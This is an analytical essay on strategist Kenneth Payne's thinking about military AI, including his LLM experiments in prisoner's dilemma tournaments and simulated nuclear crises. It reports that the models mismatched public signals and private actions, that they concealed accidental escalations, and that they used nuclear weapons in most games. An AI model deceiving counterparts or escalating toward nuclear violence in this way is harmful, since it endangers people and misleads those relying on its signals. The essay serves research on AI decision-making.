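The rule about intentions is the hardest for a machine to follow. Payne's main doubt about AI is that it is bad at working out what people are thinking, yet this rule requires it to understand a commander who may not yet have decided what he wants. Ordering the machine to be creative also makes surprises more likely. The rules are more useful as goals for designers than as instructions for present-day weapons. They also leave the morality of each killing to whoever gives the orders. In the Carnegie Council interview,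 Payne doubted that a tactical commander who had followed the instructions on the box would be responsible for a machine's unexpected act, and thought liability would probably lie with companies and governments.

At the strategic level he was more interested in teams of people and machines. He told the Carnegie Council about "centaur" chess, in which human players try out their ideas on a computer before they move, and about a choreographer who works with suggestions from an algorithm trained on footage of dancers. In the book he imagines a strategic version, the "Universal Schelling Machine", named after Thomas Schelling, the Cold War theorist of threats and bargaining. War on the Rocks complains that he ends this thought experiment with more questions than answers. The people in the team might trust the machine too much or ignore it, and an enemy might not know whether to treat the team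 as human.

Payne's closest thing to evidence was a recent war game by RAND, an American research organisation, about a crisis between China and the United States with its allies. The organisers told the players to imagine that autonomous systems were helping both sides make strategic decisions. As Payne remembered it, each side feared that the other would leave more to its machines, so each hurried to escalate first. As far as he knew, no computers took part, so the game tested how people expect machines to behave. Those expectations are dangerous even when they are wrong if they are enough to cause escalation. Payne called for more experiments.

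*I, Warbot* reached a wider public than his earlier books. Boffins Books' page for *I, Warbot* (2023) carries the line "An Economist Best Book of 2021". Theo Farrell, a scholar of strategic culture who has written with Payne, praised the book on the publisher's page and called the rewritten laws "quite terrifying".

### What Payne expected in 2021

In the Carnegie Council interview that November, Payne said that machines would change tactical decisions first, for example in flying a fighter aircraft. He found it "entirely plausible" that they would go on to change some operational decisions, such as when to bring up reserves. Humans would keep a role in strategy "for the duration of my lifetime", he said, because it depends on what the enemy intends, how hard each side will fight and what one's own side wants. He thought answering those questions took creativity, imagination and empathy.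 He said there had to be a "firebreak" between the operational and strategic levels at which people took over, though he couldn't say exactly where it should be.

He also thought general AI was "a very long way" off, and admitted that his scepticism might come from having spent much more time on human minds than on AI. His interviewer took the book to mean that a machine could never be a true strategist. Payne's own answer was milder: AI was a brilliant tactician but "a bit of a duffer" at strategy, "for now, at least".

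Payne's favourite example of strategic empathy was Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis. In his telling, General Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, urged an invasion of Cuba, and Kennedy asked what Khrushchev would do. LeMay said Khrushchev would do nothing. Soviet forces on the island had tactical nuclear weapons, and Payne thinks an invasion would have started a third world war. The story shows how much can depend on imagining an opponent's reaction. But LeMay was human too, so how much empathy a government would lose by using a machine depends on whom the machine replaces.

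Payne doubted that states would agree to limit military AI, for three reasons.

- **Definition.** AI covers many techniques, and some already shape decisions that look human. The pilot of an F-35 fires the missile, but relies on software that has combined and interpreted the intelligence about the target.
- **Verification.** Building a nuclear weapon takes large facilities that inspectors can look for. A state could turn a crewed system into an autonomous one with a single software upload, and outsiders would struggle to tell.
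- **Incentive.** If AI brings a large military advantage, each state has a strong reason to cheat and to suspect the others of cheating.

These reasons count most against a general ban on AI in weapons. A promise to keep people in charge of launching nuclear missiles would not require a definition of AI, although outsiders would still find it hard to check. Payne concluded that democracies should concentrate on controlling their own systems by testing them and requiring them to explain their actions and check back with people. He also feared that less scrupulous rivals would push democracies to be more permissive than they wanted.

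In the same interview he criticised two ways of thinking about military technology. Determinists treat a new invention as the main or only cause of change, as if it had come from nowhere. Payne thinks war, culture and technology all affect one another. American AI, for example, grew out of a mixture of government money, venture capital, universities and start-ups that China could not easily copy. "Reactionaries" insist that war is the same as ever. Payne agreed that it would still be violence between groups of humans, but said this "doesn't get you very far" in understanding what AI would change.

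Payne placed himself among the "revolutionaries", and some of his forecasts come close to the determinism he criticises. In 2016 he said that the speed of AI would force people out of the loop, and in 2021 he called its use in combat inevitable. He attributes this partly to each state's fear of falling behind its rivals, not to the technology alone. Even so, in his account culture can influence how a state uses autonomous weapons but has little effect on whether it uses them.

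## Professor of Strategy: policy advice and experiments with language models

King's gives no date for Payne's promotion to Professor of Strategy. Parliament's record of his evidence suggests that he was promoted between September 2022 and April 2023, when a source first gives him the title.

### Advising on military AI

In February 2023 Payne gave a plenary address at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), an intergovernmental meeting in The Hague. According to HCSS, a Dutch think tank, he spoke about how language models could affect strategy now that they could interpret and anticipate human decision-makers.

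In July 2026, his RUSI biography described him as a Senior Associate Fellow in its Cyber and Tech group, a commissioner of the Global Commission that grew out of the REAIM summit, and specialist adviser to the House of Commons Defence Committee for its work on AI. The biography gives no starting dates, but he was probably advising the committee by about 2024, because HCSS already listed that role when the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, created in October 2023, was still "recently formed".

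HCSS also reports that he was invited to consult with the UN body, has appeared before parliamentary committees in Britain and the Netherlands, and contributed to the US National Security Commission on AI, which finished its work in 2021. None of these biographies mentions evidence to the Integrated Review, the British government's 2021 review of defence and foreign policy.

### Empathy, the prisoner's dilemma and risk

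King's College London says Payne is currently studying how empathy and personality shape strategy, using the Kennedy administration as a case study. Language models gave him a second way to study the subject, because he could have them predict what an opponent would do and then compare the prediction with what happened.

He began with the prisoner's dilemma, a much simpler contest than a nuclear crisis. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the game. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Both score 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player scores 5 and the other gets nothing.

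In a single round, defecting always pays better. In a repeated game a player can punish a defection later, so cooperation may pay if the game is likely to go on. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and never forgives it, and let *p* be the chance that the match ends after each round. A player who always cooperates can expect 3/*p* points. One who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, an expected total of 5 + (1 − *p*)/*p*. Cooperation wins if *p* is below one half. At 10 per cent it earns 30 points against 14, and at 75 per cent it earns 4 against about 5.3. (This ignores the experiment's cap of 30 rounds.)

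Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments, setting the chance of a match ending after each round at 10, 25 or 75 per cent. The language models competed with ten standard strategies such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Each tournament began with 24 players, who all played each other, making 276 matches. The researchers then multiplied the number of players using each strategy by the square of its score relative to the average, so a strategy scoring 20 per cent above average grew by 44 per cent before rounding. They repeated this over five phases.

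The models made almost 32,000 decisions and gave a reason for each. They nearly always survived. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile populations, where cooperation ruined them. Anthropic's Claude, which played in only one tournament, was the most willing to restore cooperation after a betrayal. Payne and Alloui-Cros call these styles "strategic fingerprints".

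They argue that the models were reasoning, not just remembering, since random endings and unfamiliar opponents made it hard to recall a winning strategy. Their evidence that the models responded to opponents is good. But scholars have written about the prisoner's dilemma for decades, and a model that recognised tit for tat from its moves was presumably drawing on that literature. The researchers also ran each combination of settings in the main experiment only once, so the fingerprints are based on many decisions but few tournaments.

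In August 2025 Payne turned to loss aversion, which he had used to explain American escalation in Vietnam. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested whether language models take more risks when a choice looks like avoiding a loss. They did in many scenarios, as prospect theory predicts for people, but a scenario about changing careers produced the reverse. Military and sporting scenarios had stronger effects than civilian and trade ones, and the wording mattered far more than whether a model calculated the expected values. The results undercut his 2018 argument that AI would favour the attacker because a machine feels no attachment to what it holds, since a language model may feel nothing and still reproduce the human pattern.

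### A nuclear crisis with three models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had language models lead two fictional nuclear powers. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

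State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 warheads to State Beta's 347, but Beta had 140 army divisions to Alpha's 16. Alpha's president was a young Harvard graduate chastened by early setbacks abroad, and Beta's premier was a cunning party veteran fond of dramatic gestures. They clearly resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev, and Payne says he drew on the US-Soviet rivalry of about 1958 to 1962.

On each turn a model worked through three steps.

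1. It assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own abilities.
2. It forecast the opponent's next move.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

Both sides moved at once and saw each other's signals and actions afterwards. The prompt showed each model its opponent's last five turns and a longer record of serious betrayals that faded by about 15 per cent a turn. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that pushed them one to three steps higher, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

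Payne based the models' possible actions on the 44-rung escalation ladder of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. His version had 30 rungs: eight concessions, a return to pre-crisis positions, 11 forms of diplomatic, economic or conventional pressure, and ten nuclear options. The models read descriptions of the actions but didn't see the numerical values used for scoring.

Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won.

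### How each model behaved

Claude, which Payne calls "a calculating hawk", won all six of its open-ended games against the other two models. At low levels of escalation its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, which made its signals credible. At higher levels its actions usually went further than its signals.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against rivals but won six of eight with deadlines. In one 20-turn game against Gemini, it mostly held back until turn 19 and then chose several tactical nuclear strikes, "strictly limited to military targets". An accident escalated the strikes into a full strategic attack. Gemini had identified GPT-5.2's pattern of threatening more than it did, and had forecast an all-out conventional effort.

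Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time, and it described its unpredictability as a tool. It was the only model to deliberately choose strategic nuclear war, which it did on turn 4 of a game whose prompt warned that the opponent was preparing to strike first.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training in which human raters rewarded cautious answers, and that a deadline could overcome that restraint. He acknowledges that he can't prove this without access to OpenAI's training. The deadline effect is also uncertain, because it rests on only four losses and six wins, and he never ran the same scenario both with and without a deadline.

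Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, yet no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Models also mistook their opponents' accidents for deliberate aggression. Payne had described a similar human bias in his Vietnam book.

### Threats, tactical strikes and strategic war

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level, and the figures for the tournament as a whole.

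| Level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | All 21 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% by at least one side, 95% by both |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Threat of strategic attack | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14%, all by accident | Three occurrences, two by accident |

The figure of 95 per cent has caused confusion because it describes two results. In the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), it is the share of games in which both sides signalled, meaning they announced, displayed or threatened nuclear force. Tactical nuclear weapons were also used in 95 per cent of games, although each individual model used them less often than it signalled.

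Even the tactical figure may include some threats, because Payne appears to count any action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, and two of the options above that level are threats of strategic attack. He records three occasions when a side made such a threat before either side had used a tactical weapon.

Nuclear pressure seldom made opponents back down. In *Shall we play a game?*, a summary for general readers, Payne (2026) says that opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after tactical nuclear use. In the full paper, however, that rate covers all 268 nuclear-level actions, including signals and threats, that were followed by another turn. For tactical use and above, the paper gives both 18 per cent and 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases). Payne concludes that the models used nuclear weapons more for compellence (forcing an opponent to give something up) than for deterrence.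 He gives no de-escalation rate for conventional actions, so it isn't clear whether nuclear ones worked any worse.

Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took, a return to pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

### How much of the escalation came from the game

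Payne's rules gave the models good reasons to escalate. After each turn, the side that had acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A model that made a concession therefore usually lost ground. Threats of strategic attack had their full effect on territory only after one side had used a tactical weapon. The models couldn't see the scores attached to each action, but they could see the territory change.

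The prompts also discouraged concessions. In the alliance scenario, the models read that weakness would set off a cascade of defections. The first-strike prompt included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action", and the one about regime survival qualified its mention of the nuclear taboo with "all options must be considered". Payne finds the unused concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but they are less puzzling than he suggests, given these instructions.

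He answers a related criticism in the paper, that the Cold War setting primed the models. He points out that each model kept its style whichever state it played, and that the three behaved very differently under the same instructions. This is a good reply to the claim that the prompt determined everything, but it doesn't explain what the models had in common. All three used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games, which could easily be a result of the rules they shared.

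*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for this objection. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players set their own aims and wrote their own moves. They found ways out of the crisis, and did so again when the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use occurred only when the analysts gave that side an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

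Deadlines may matter for a similar reason. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a known final round led to conflict in every observed game. Game theory predicts this, because nobody can punish an attack in the last round, which makes it tempting to attack in the round before, and so on back to the start. But the effect seems to depend on the model. In Payne's games, deadlines more than doubled GPT-5.2's average escalation but hardly changed Claude's or Gemini's.

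Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on single decisions. In 76 escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. No model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent. These rates look far lower than Payne's, partly because a long game offers many chances to escalate. If two players each had a one-in-ten chance of choosing a nuclear option on each of 15 turns, 96 per cent of games would include at least one. But length is only part of the explanation, because the 268 nuclear-level actions made up about 40 per cent of all the models' actions in Payne's games.

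Jensen and colleagues also found that when they asked an escalation question five times, all five answers matched only 43 per cent of the time. Adding sentences about an existential threat and a possible nuclear strike raised the nuclear rate for three of the eight models. Touchent (2026) found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. With so much variation, 21 games can show that these models are capable of nuclear escalation but can't give a reliable rate for it.

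Another explanation is the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that published nuclear strategy focuses much more on threats and resolve than on accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Payne also mentions Cold War literature as a possible cause. But Panda and Reddie misread him when they say he blames training from human feedback for the escalation. He thinks it made GPT-5.2 more restrained.

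They also argue more broadly that games between AI models provide evidence about AI models, not about people. Payne compares his results with the record since 1945, in which no leader has used a nuclear weapon. Those leaders faced real deaths and were not scored on territory. No humans played his game, so he can't say whether people would have escalated less under the same rules.

### What Payne has revised since 2021

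In 2021 Payne thought AI was a poor strategist mainly because it couldn't work out what people were thinking. He now credits language models with "rich theory of mind". In the 2026 games their forecasts were often close, and Claude's were off by an average of 85 points on a scale up to 1,000. This is a substantial change of view, but the paper doesn't mention it, though it cites *I, Warbot*.

The evidence supports a narrower claim. Payne calls the models' assessments of their opponents "unprompted", but he asked for them in the first step. The models were also predicting other models, which chose from a fixed menu of options, and their predictions failed badly when GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour near a deadline. In 2021 Payne said that strategy also requires working out what one's own side wants, which the scenarios largely settled in advance.

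His views on emotion have changed less. He still suggests that the models crossed the nuclear threshold easily because they lack human fear, though he acknowledges that they may pick up some emotional biases from language. In 2018 he expected that a machine without a body would not care about prestige. Claude repeatedly justified escalation by saying that it could not let itself look weak. But the scenarios described looking weak as disastrous, so these statements are little evidence of whether it would defend its prestige without being told to.

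Payne, who earlier doubted machine strategists, does not want them in command. He said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He is concerned that models already advise human strategists and influence their discussions, and will do so more as they improve. The "firebreak" he wanted in 2021 would keep the final decision with people, but it would not stop a model from influencing which options they consider.

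### Machine Minds AI

Payne is now trying to turn the simulations into a product. King's College London's *Meet the Spinouts* (2026), published on 11 June, names him as academic lead of Machine Minds AI, one of eight prospective spinouts joining a 12-month university programme. Machine Minds AI's software is meant to let national security professionals practise making decisions under pressure in realistic crises, with human and AI participants. The programme helps researchers explore whether their work could support a business, and only four of the 18 ventures it had supported by then had become spinouts.

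Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames using language models should not inform planning, doctrine or policy without a safety case that others can audit. For now, he thinks, open-ended games are best used to test AI advisers for faults. A training exercise carries less risk than a game meant to guide policy, but officers could still learn bad habits from AI opponents that never concede. If Payne also recorded how the human participants played, he could begin to compare people and models under the same rules.
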